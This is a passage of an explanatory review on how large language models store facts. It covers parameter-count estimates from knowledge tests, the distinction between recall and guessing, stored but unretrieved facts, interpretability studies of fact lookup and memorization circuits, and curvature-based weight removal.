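In the April version, a right answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. Li averaged the points within each tier and then across tiers. He fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open-weight models, whose developers have published their weights and sizes. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The line was

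score = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132,

so a tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.917, which means that size accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores.

Li also found that for open-weight mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters, the ones used on any one token (R² of 0.79 against 0.51). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts also store facts. But the gap in R² exaggerates the difference, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow for a good fit. When Li predicted each model's size from a fit to the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

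Li also concluded that newer models know no more than older ones of the same size. Newer models do much better on reasoning tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Li found that scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. On his own questions, scores changed by −0.1 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.3 to +0.1). The counting argument doesn't imply this result. Models in controlled experiments store far less than their precision allows, so better training could in principle have packed in more facts. Apparently it hasn't, at least for the kind of facts Li asked about.

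### The dispute over closed models

Reading the line backwards gives an estimate of a model's size from its score. Li's April estimates included 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates spread quickly on social media, and two researchers soon reproduced the results and posted a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong.

In the re-analysis, 131 of the 1,400 questions, mainly hard ones, had ambiguous or wrong answers. In 86 of the 345 questions about computer scientists, the name belonged to at least two researchers with 50 or more citations each. Other questions had debatable answers that could not be filtered out automatically. For example, the University of Oxford received its royal charter in 1248, but there is evidence of teaching there in 1096.

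The scoring had a larger effect. The paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but Li's code raised every negative score to zero. Small models tend to give a wrong answer rather than decline. If a small model gets 10 of 200 questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines the rest, it scores −0.7 without this floor and 0 with it. The floor therefore raises the scores of small models and flattens the line. A ten-point higher score corresponds to a model about 4.8 times as large on Li's line, but about 2.3 times as large on the steeper line from the re-analysis.

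Li accepted the criticism. He tried combinations of floors, penalties and calibration models, and got estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He wrote that he should have reported a range, and that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier can score below zero and the floor no longer matters. It also removes 89 ambiguous questions and uses 93 open-weight models, with an R² of 0.910. The three sets of estimates, in trillions of parameters, are:

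| Model | Li, April 2026 | Re-analysis | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's numbers are too high because its own right answers defined tier 6, and Li left it out of the revised paper's main table. The uncertainty is also large for the other models. For GPT-5.5, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 8.3 trillion in the re-analysis and from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion in Li's revision.

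None of these scoring rules is obviously right. One commenter on the re-analysis pointed out that the formula is arbitrary and that the floor gives a tighter fit to models of known size. For Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, the re-analysis estimated 0.7 trillion and Li's April version estimated 3.1 trillion. Both were close for DeepSeek-V3. The two researchers take the drop in the GPT-5.5 estimate from 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion as evidence that such estimates depend too much on choices of method, and do not claim that the lower figure is correct.

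The general findings held up much better. The re-analysis tested again for improvement over time with controls for the developer and the model family, without the landmark models, and with and without the floor. The trend stayed close to zero in every case. AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a Stanford release, includes the individual answers, so readers can try other scoring rules. It counts refusals as wrong.

### Why the fit gives no bits per parameter

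The slope of Li's line relating knowledge to parameters depends mostly on how he chose the questions, so it doesn't give a storage rate. The five landmark models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Kimi K2.5, span a factor of about 2,000 in size, in four steps that average a factor of 6.7. A model one step larger can answer one more tier of questions, which is a seventh of the total score, or about 14 points. That is 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, close to the 15 or 16 that Li measured. If he had spaced the landmarks twice as far apart on a logarithmic scale, the slope would have been about half as steep for the same models.

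If models store a fixed number of bits per parameter, a model with ten times the parameters would hold ten times as many facts. Its score is only 15 points higher because each tier covers a much larger range of model sizes than the one before. The good fit still shows that models from many developers come to know obscure facts in roughly the same order as model size increases, which the choice of landmarks didn't guarantee.

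To calculate bits per parameter, Li would need to know how many facts each model stores and how many bits each fact takes. The questions cover only a tiny sample of those facts. If every answer were a founding year with 250 equally likely values, the 1,400 answers would contain about 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes, whereas a trillion-parameter model storing 2 bits per parameter would hold 250 gigabytes. Scaling up from the sample would require knowing how many other facts are equally obscure, and there is no list of them. Attempts to make a model write out everything it knows also run into difficulties.

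The scatter around the line is also wide enough to hide large differences in storage. Suppose one model stores twice as much per parameter as another of the same size. If it scores as well as a model with twice the parameters, its score is only about 5 points higher than the other's. Longer training alone roughly doubled storage per parameter in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and the score doesn't distinguish the effect of longer training, or of text with more facts in it, from the effect of size.

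Outsiders can't easily measure how often a fact appears in a model's training text. For Li's computer scientists, citation counts and a related index together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognized each person. At least 86% of models recognized researchers who were linked to a widely used software tool or had their own Wikipedia page, however often they were cited, compared with 34% on average for other researchers with similar citation counts. Even famous things have obscure facts, since few of the pages that mention a famous bridge give the year it opened. For subjects with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time.

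Training after the main run also affects scores, because it teaches a model when to decline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% in the revised version, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. The newer model declined 85% of the tier-5 questions, compared with 15% for the older one. On Li's line, the gap in scores corresponds to a more than twentyfold difference in size, but Li attributes most of the gap to the refusals.

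The same weights can give two very different size estimates. Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate text before answering. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points higher with this mode on, which raised its estimated size by a factor of 12. Among models of known size, Nvidia's Nemotron-70B was estimated at about 490 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion instead of 109 billion.

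### Right answers without a stored fact

A model can give the right answer without having stored the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have memorized her birthplace, or it may have inferred Sweden from her Swedish-sounding name, without having stored anything about Lindgren in particular.

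They divide the completions of a language model into four types. The examples are completions by GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Retrieves a memorized fact | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore |
| Heuristics recall | Answers confidently from a cue in the name or the wording | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → Ukraine |
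| Guesswork | Gives an answer of the right kind without confidence | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (the right answer is Berlin) |
| Generic language modeling | Continues the text without stating a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → the |

To separate the types, the researchers check whether the completion states a fact at all, and then whether the model is confident. They count an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the sentence. To find heuristics, they use invented subjects such as Serok Nuvrome, because a confident answer about someone who doesn't exist can't come from memory.

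For real subjects, they look for three cues that could help the model guess. The answer may appear in the subject's name. The model may link the name to a place, which they test by asking where the name is common. The sentence alone may suggest the answer, which they test by replacing the subject with "he", "she" or "it". They count a fact as exact recall only if the model answers correctly and confidently, none of the cues is present, and the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views, since models are more likely to have memorized facts about popular subjects.

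Saynova and colleagues applied the cue and popularity tests to 1,209 facts that interpretability researchers often use because GPT-2 XL completes them correctly. For 510 facts, or 42%, the model could have found the answer from a cue. The cue was the wording alone in 335 cases, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. Another 478 facts, or 40%, had no detected cue and a popular subject, which makes exact recall plausible. Most of the remaining 18% had no detected cue but concerned subjects that few people look up, so the model may not have memorized them either.

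The 42% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often GPT-2 XL relied on cues. In 338 of the 510 cases, the subject was popular, so the model may have memorized the fact as well. The test for cues in the wording is also loose, because it flags an answer that appears anywhere among the top ten predictions for the sentence without its subject. But the tests also miss some cues. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL invented subjects, they found 1,771 confident completions in which they detected no cue. Some of these seem to come from similar names, as when the model linked an invented "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy. The researchers could not test for guesswork on the 1,209 facts because each has only one wording.

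Interpretability results also depend on whether a model recalls or infers an answer. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence and then restores one internal state at a time to find which ones bring back the original answer. MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, were decisive only for exact recall. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the end of the sentence mattered most, and for heuristics no position stood out. When the researchers mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in equal parts, the average showed the exact-recall pattern, even though the other two types did not show it separately. Averaging over correct answers can therefore give the impression that a model looks up every fact in the same place, when it looks up only some of them.

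Cues also lower the number of bits needed to store a fact. For example, a surname is a clue to a person's country of birth, so part of what looks like a long list of memorized citizenships may be a short rule about names plus the exceptions.

No one has measured how large this part is for current models. GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, and many of the 1,209 facts are about languages, religions and places, which can often be guessed from names and wording. Li's questions probably contain fewer such cues, because many ask for a founding year, which a name rarely reveals. He also removed questions whose answer a model could calculate. But some of the remaining questions ask which country a mountain is in, and the mountain's name can narrow that down. Li attributes part of the roughly 8% that a typical model scores on tier 7 to lucky or partly informed guesses. A proper measurement would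 compare a model's answers with those of a model that has learned the same patterns but never seen the facts.

### Facts a model stores but can't retrieve

A wrong answer can also mislead, because the model may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested how often this happens in 13 models from Google and OpenAI. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions about each.

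To find out whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers recreate the conditions in which it probably learned it. They show it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and have it either continue the text or answer a question about what comes next. They count the fact as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of these two tasks. They count it as known if the model passes a harder test, in which it has to answer four questions without any context and get all four right more than half the time. For the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, two questions ask for the club, in different wordings, and two ask for the band.

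The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they missed at least one of the four questions for 26% to 34% of the facts, and with thinking for 11% or 12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failures to retrieve encoded facts became more common over the same range because the larger models had encoded more facts.

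Rare facts were much harder to retrieve but only slightly less likely to be encoded. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most viewed fifth | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts known with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

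Thinking probably helps here by letting the model find facts it has already stored. The questions don't require multi-step reasoning. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that a model didn't know without it, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking made a model's answers to a question more consistent, which is evidence against the idea that it only gives the model more chances to guess. In concurrent work, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues attribute the benefit to two effects. The extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, and it can include related facts that make the right one easier to retrieve. Li's results fit the retrieval explanation. Thinking raised scores by 2.3 points on average over 30 pairs of models, mostly in the middle tiers, and didn't help on tier 7,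 where the models have probably stored little to retrieve.

The size of the gap between encoded and known facts depends on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded after one success with a long preceding context, but counts as known only after four successes without one, so some gap would appear even if retrieval worked fairly well. The context may also help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to leave out facts that a reader could guess. Allen-Zhu and Li's models that could only recite a fixed biography had encoded its facts by this standard, but had not stored them by Allen-Zhu and Li's own. The looser standard is better for counting bits, because facts that a model can only recite also take up space.

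Most of the models did worse on questions that reversed the order in the source text. GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of the forward questions about facts it had encoded and 74% of the reverse ones. With four answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and only have trouble producing the reverse answer. The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Choosing among four options takes at most 2 bits, while naming one band out of thousands takes 10 or more, so a model that has stored only part of the reverse link could pass the first test and fail the second. If large models have to store each direction separately, as Lu and colleagues' models did, some of their failures on reverse questions would be gaps in storage.

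*Inside-Out* (2025) instead looks for stored facts in a model's internal activity. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge when some function of its internal state ranks possible answers more accurately than any function of its output. Across three models, the internal scores measured more knowledge than the external ones, with an average relative gap of 40%. A model can rank answers correctly with only part of the information it would need to produce the right one, so the 40% can't be converted into bits.

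Both studies imply that ordinary questions miss some of what a model stores, and the page-view results suggest that they miss more of the rare facts than of the common ones. The best models encode nearly all of the Wikipedia facts, but those facts are fairly prominent, so the finding doesn't extend to facts like those in Li's hardest tiers. Even without the penalty for wrong answers, the best models answered only 22% to 28% of the tier 7 questions correctly. Li's test doesn't show how many of the answers they missed were stored, because it has no counterpart to the Wikipedia run-up.

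## Tracing how a trained model looks a fact up

Asking a model questions can show that it has stored a fact, but not which weights hold the fact or how the model retrieves it. Interpretability researchers investigate this by recording a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and changing some of them to see how this affects the answer. They have learned a good deal about how a fact moves through a transformer once the model has found it, but much less about how the MLP layers find it.

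### MLP layers as memories

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work as key-value memories. Each neuron's input weights act as a key, and its output weights act as a value. The neuron becomes active when the vector at the current token position resembles its key, and it adds its value to that vector in proportion to its activity. The layer's output is then a sum of values, as in the outer-product memories that researchers build by hand.

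In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that matter for a particular fact. In a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", these were mainly early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. A position in a transformer cannot use information from later positions, so the model has to load many facts about the Colosseum before the prompt specifies which one is needed. In 2023 Geva and colleagues described the remaining steps. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, and attention layers there extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

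Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights of a layer that causal tracing had picked out, and later did this for 10,000 facts. These edits suggested that tracing finds where a model stores a fact. But Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best layers to edit are often not the ones that tracing identifies. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the original fact was stored. Jacques Thibodeau had already suggested that such an edit may just add a "loud" new fact.

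### Several mechanisms for one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the last step, in which the model turns what it has loaded about the subject into an answer. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, an openly released model. Each of its attention layers has many heads, which independently move information between positions. A model's output scores are, to a good approximation, a sum of contributions from its heads and MLP layers. Each head's contribution is a sum over the tokens it reads from, so the researchers could measure how much each head added to the score for "Italy" by reading "Colosseum" and how much by reading "country".

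They found four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it reads | What it favours in the Colosseum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The subject | Attributes of the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | The relation | Countries, such as Italy and Spain |
| Mixed heads | Both | Countries, and Italy in particular |
| MLP layers at the last token | Probably the relation | Many countries, with no preference for Italy |

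No single mechanism is reliable, but all four contribute to Italy's score, so it ends up the highest. Nichani and colleagues' attention-only memory works similarly, adding everything associated with France to a list of capitals.

Much of the evidence comes from cases where the mechanisms favour wrong answers. Some subject heads raise the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads favour nearly the same cities whatever country the prompt names. Replacing the outputs of the strongest relation heads with outputs from other prompts did not reduce performance on average. The dataset was small and handwritten, and included only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Other models had similar mechanisms, although relation heads may depend more on the subject in larger models.

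A list of countries is the same for every landmark, so a model needs to store it only once. The information specific to the Colosseum has to come from the model's representation of the subject, where the MLP layers have added it.

The result may also help explain why models have trouble with reversed questions. A subject head can only map the Colosseum to Italy, and training that strengthens this mapping does nothing for the reverse one. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect.

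### The sports of 1,500 athletes

In December 2023 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published Fact Finding, a study of the loading step. The researchers asked Pythia 2.8B which sport an athlete plays. Each prompt gave the example that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by an athlete's name and "plays the sport of". From several thousand athletes listed in Wikidata, they kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport the model predicted with a probability above 50%. They chose this threshold to limit lucky guesses, since a model guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

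The researchers then removed the parts of the model that the lookup didn't need. One attention head in layer 16 was mainly responsible for reading the sport from the last token of the athlete's name, and several later heads mostly repeated its output. The researchers replaced everything from that layer onwards with a fixed linear calculation based on the head's weights. Next they tried reading the sport from earlier layers, giving the model only the athlete's name, and removing attention after the first two layers (0 and 1).

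| What remained of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, because of how they chose the athletes |
| Layers before 16, then the linear calculation | 98% |
| Layers 0 to 6, then the linear calculation | about 90% |
| The same, with only the name as input and no attention after layer 1 | 85% |
| The same, without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |
| The same, with fixed attention, for two-token names only | 86% |

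The last figure is for a different set of athletes, so it doesn't mean that fixing the attention helped. For these athletes, the first two layers simply add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in all, then turn the sum into a vector from which a linear calculation can read the sport.

Because the model retrieves an athlete's sport without any context, the researchers compare the early layers to an embedding table. The model's own embedding table has vectors only for single tokens, but "Michael Jordan" is two tokens and its meaning isn't the sum of theirs. On this view, the early layers produce a vector for the whole name, a multi-token embedding, from which later layers can read the sport and other attributes. The study supports this view for one type of fact in one model. The last token of a name isn't always the right place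 to look, since the model seems to identify some athletes with long names before reaching the end.

With three possible sports, the 1,500 facts contain at most about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. Each neuron has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights, so the five layers have roughly 256 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, they could store about 200,000 times as much information as the athletes' sports require. The researchers were therefore looking for a very small table in layers that must also store many other things.

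### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The five layers have to respond to combinations of first and last names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but the model shouldn't predict that anyone called Michael Duncan does. Google DeepMind tested two ways the layers might do this.

The simpler hypothesis was that individual neurons detect full names. For example, a neuron could add 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtract 1, and output the result only if it is positive, so that it responds only when both names are present. To save space, each neuron would do this for several athletes, and many neurons would work in parallel. Whenever a neuron recognized an athlete, it would supply all the facts the model knows about that person. All three tested predictions of this hypothesis failed.

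- *The five layers work independently of one another.* The researchers cut the connections between pairs of layers by replacing the signal with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from the first of the five.
- *The same neurons matter for every fact about a person.* The model knew nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his college's state, his shirt number and his film *Space Jam*. The researchers switched off one neuron at a time and measured the effect on each fact. Neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the years 1984, when he joined the NBA, and 1992, when he played at the Olympics.
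- *The neurons that add the sport do the combining themselves.* The researchers took a neuron's average activity for Michael Jordan, subtracted its activity for other Michaels and for other Jordans, and added its activity for unrelated names. This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for a neuron that responds only to the full name, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for one that merely adds the two names up. Typically only about 23% of this excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had done most of the combining.

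Each test has a weakness. For example, if the first layer always changed its input in the same fixed way, cutting its connections would do damage even if the layers weren't building on one another. But the three tests are quite different, so dismissing all their results would take a separate explanation for each.

Under the other hypothesis, hash and lookup, the first layers scramble the sum of the two names into a vector nearly unrelated to the vector for any other name, and later layers match that vector to a sport. The scrambling is needed because a neuron that takes the plain sum as input can't pick out the right people. Suppose it responds when its total passes a threshold. The totals for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan add up to the same number as the totals for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs contain the same four names. If both real players pass the threshold, at least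 one of the other two must pass it too.

A layer with random weights can scramble names, so the hypothesis in its strict form predicts that the early layers contain no information about particular athletes. The results were mixed:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody can read the sport from the scrambling layers | A linear classifier, tested on athletes left out of its training, improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
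| Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger MLP outputs |
| Early layers break the rule that the two pairs of names add up to the same total | The MLP outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to breaking it completely |
| Later layers use information unique to each athlete | One neuron could still pick out baseball players, slightly better than chance, after the researchers removed what each athlete's vector had in common with the others |

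The first two results rule out the strict form. The last result is ambiguous, because each athlete's vector is noisy and the procedure may not have fully removed what baseball players have in common. A looser version, in which the early layers mostly scramble but also store a little about known athletes, fits all the results. But this version would be very hard to falsify, and the researchers regard their attempt at a full explanation as mostly a failure.

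One neuron in layer 5 was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of the neuron's job was to amplify a baseball signal that was already there, but it still worked fairly well (83%) with that signal removed from its input. It also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". So even the neuron with the clearest role doesn't have a single meaning, and knowing its role doesn't explain how the model recognizes any particular player.

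### Why the intermediate steps may have no meaning

Google DeepMind also argued that the failure was to be expected, because a lookup has no meaningful intermediate steps to find. It distinguished microfeatures, which identify a single example (such as "this is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share (such as "the first name is George"). In pure memorization, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps with the answer. If one did, the model could use it to guess the sport of athletes it had never seen, and the task would no longer be pure memorization.

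A circuit explanation breaks a calculation into simple steps whose intermediate results must be meaningful. In pure memorization, an intermediate result can only be a macrofeature that doesn't affect the answer or some combination of microfeatures. For example, the model tracks whether a first name is George, but this is little help in predicting the sport. A combination of microfeatures might be a neuron with an activity of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. No general property explains this pattern, so the only full description of the neuron is the list of its activities. The layers add such lists together, and training has adjusted them so that the right sport gets the highest total for each athlete.

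This description is exact but useless as an explanation. For 1,500 athletes and 50,000 neurons, it consists of 75 million numbers, while the table of sports that the neurons jointly produce takes 300 bytes. It would be better to list the athletes and their sports directly, but then the neurons would play no part in the explanation.

Any network with a finite set of possible inputs can be described by listing every neuron's activity for each input. For an image classifier, that could mean listing the activity for each of 70,000 pictures. But many of the classifier's neurons also have a shorter description, such as "responds to a vertical edge on the left", which applies to new pictures too. The researchers claim that pure memorization has no such shorter description.

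Most real facts are less pure than this. The researchers use "memorization with rules of thumb" for mixtures of rules and exceptions, such as English plurals. The term also covers items with two facts that nearly always go together, which a model can store in less space than if it stored each separately. A player's league and sport are an example, and Chughtai and colleagues often saw the same heads extract "NBA" and "basketball" together.

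A rule of thumb is a macrofeature, so researchers can look for it inside the network and explain that part of the calculation. Only the exceptions then have to be a bare lookup, which softens the conclusion. For the athletes, the exceptions are probably most of the task. If clues in a name made the right sport 60% likely and the other two 20% each, the model would still need 1.4 bits per athlete, compared with 1.6 without clues. The explainable share would be larger for citizenships, which names predict much better.

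The argument rules out intermediate results that mean something in terms of athletes and sports, but it doesn't rule out a short description of how the network stores the table. The hand-built memories have such a description, although many of their intermediate numbers mean nothing. A similar description of Pythia's five layers would let a reader understand how they store the athletes' sports.

Pythia may use a storage scheme that the study didn't test, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. For example, each neuron could make a weak, nearly independent prediction and the network could add the predictions up, as in the statistical method called bagging. Finding the right scheme is hard because an experiment that rules out one scheme leaves many similar ones possible. So the study is good evidence that Pythia doesn't use the simplest schemes, but much weaker evidence that it uses none that people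 could describe. Researchers could also ask why the model gives an answer instead of how, for example by tracing the answer back to the training documents that most influenced it.

### Recognizing a name

If a model had one neuron for each person or place, its way of looking up facts would be easy to explain. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized version of this scheme with features in place of neurons. An MLP layer combines the first and last names into a "Michael Jordan" feature, and the weights from this feature to the output features encode the facts about him. The paper acknowledges that readers who know about superposition may doubt that this holds in a real network, where features are spread over many neurons.

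Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that respond to a particular entity. They ran seven models on prompts about 200 popular people, places and other subjects, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each subject, they chose the neuron whose activity was strongest and most consistent across the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the chosen neurons were in the first six.

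They then reversed and tripled the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama. A score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 subjects, suppressing the subject's neuron clearly damaged recall of that subject without disrupting the model in general.

In another test, they replaced the subject's name with "X" and turned on one neuron. They used only the 109 questions for which the model, given the real name, had the right answer among its top five predictions. With the subject's own neuron on, the right answer was in the top five 63% of the time, compared with 1.8% with a different subject's neuron on. The 63% is probably a little high, because they tried several strengths for each subject and kept the best.

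These neurons probably help the model identify the subject, and the facts about it seem to be stored elsewhere. The neuron for Obama usually responded to misspellings of his name too, and another neuron responded to several forms of "FBI", so these two don't just detect a fixed string of tokens. But in the list of chosen neurons, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, so some of the neurons may respond to a word rather than to an entity.

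The scheme can't cover everything a model knows, because the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have only about 114,000 neurons and Wikipedia has millions of subjects. Yona and colleagues tested only popular subjects, and the effects were weaker and less consistent in models from other developers. Their results also differ from Google DeepMind's result for Michael Jordan, where no small group of neurons seemed to matter for all nine facts. The two studies used different models, and Google DeepMind's test covered only layers 2 to 6 of Pythia, so a neuron that identifies Jordan could be in layer 0 or 1.

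### Several layers and backup routes

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process a subject before the model can give a fact about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the subject's vector without changing the answer. On average, this was layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Then they looked for layers they could skip. To skip a layer, they gave it activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so it could contribute nothing about Merkel. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need that layer. They ended with a set of layers that were all necessary.

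The sets contained about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding table as a layer. In Qwen, 79% of the sets skipped at least one layer along the way, and in Llama 33% did. This agrees with the gradual lookup in Pythia, where no single layer produced the sport.

When the researchers let the search continue into deeper layers, it found a different working set for more than 80% of the facts in both models. These backup routes were longer and ended much later, at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. If the later layers hold a second copy of a fact, that fact takes up capacity twice. But the experiment doesn't show whether the copies are separate, since a backup route can share some layers with the main one. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the backup routes when nobody interferes with it.

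Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation for Hase's puzzle about editing. If a fact has to pass through several layers, an edit to any necessary layer can change the answer, whether or not that layer stores the fact. They call the common view that a fact is stored in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading. However, their method shows which layers a model needs, and some of those layers may only convert the subject's vector into a form the next layer can use.

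### Reciting a passage

Models can also reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuits involved in this in GPT-Neo-125m, a small model whose training text is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about 16 million Wikipedia passages and kept the 4,047 for which it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model stopped reproducing the passage and generated different text.

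They studied how recitation starts and how it continues. For the start, they compared the prompt with a similar one after which the model did predict the token it needed. For the continuation, they supplied the next token of the original passage and compared the result with the model's own choice of token. In each case, they swapped activations between the two versions to find the smallest set of connections between components that accounted for the difference.

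| | Starting to recite | Continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit | 141 | 14 |
| Share of all connections | 0.43% | 0.04% |
| Share of the full effect it reproduced | 95% | 98% |

The circuit for starting a recitation also controlled whether the model continued it. Disrupting this circuit cut the model's accuracy at predicting the passage's next token from 97% to about 12%. The 14-connection circuit reproduced only 41% of the effect on starting a recitation. Disrupting either circuit also stopped most recitation of computer code and general web text, but the circuits were much less effective at making the model recite other kinds of text.

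Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger controls when the model recites and that the stored text itself is spread through the model. Niklas Stoehr and colleagues had earlier found that memorized passages were hard to change even by targeting the weights most involved in them. The size of the circuits fits Lasy and colleagues' suggestion. The model has about 32,500 connections, so specifying the 141 in the circuit takes about 1,300 bits, while the recited passages total about 200,000 tokens. The list of connections is too short to contain the text, which must be in the weights of the components they connect.

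The evidence for a trigger is weaker than the evidence that the text is elsewhere. Most of the paper's examples are short entries about athletes that follow a common template, and the model often starts reciting by choosing a full stop instead of "who" after a phrase like "is a South Korean fencer", so the circuit may partly be choosing between two ways of writing such an entry. The circuit also stopped working when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the matched prompts, but they expected this because such replacements can disrupt a model in unrelated ways.

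## Separating stored facts from the rest of the model

If a language model stored its memorized passages and facts in separate weights, someone could remove those weights and keep a smaller, fact-free core that still reads, writes and reasons. Some researchers have looked for such a core by removing weights from a trained model and measuring which abilities it loses. Others have built models that store facts separately from the start.

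### Ordering weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed weights from OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They chose what to remove by its effect on the loss. A trained model's weights lie near a minimum of the loss, so a small change to them makes predictions worse. The loss rises more steeply in some directions than in others, and curvature measures how steeply it rises.

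For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because the model reproduces the passage only if a particular combination of weights is almost exactly right. Earlier research had therefore linked memorization to high curvature. Merullo and colleagues noticed that memorization is instead linked to low curvature when curvature is averaged over many passages, because each passage depends on a different combination of weights.

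Suppose a change in one direction ruins the prediction of one token in a million, with a curvature of 10,000 for that token, and affects no others. Its average curvature is 0.01. A change that slightly damages a mechanism used for every token, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1. Average curvature is therefore much lower in directions used for memorization than in directions that many inputs share.

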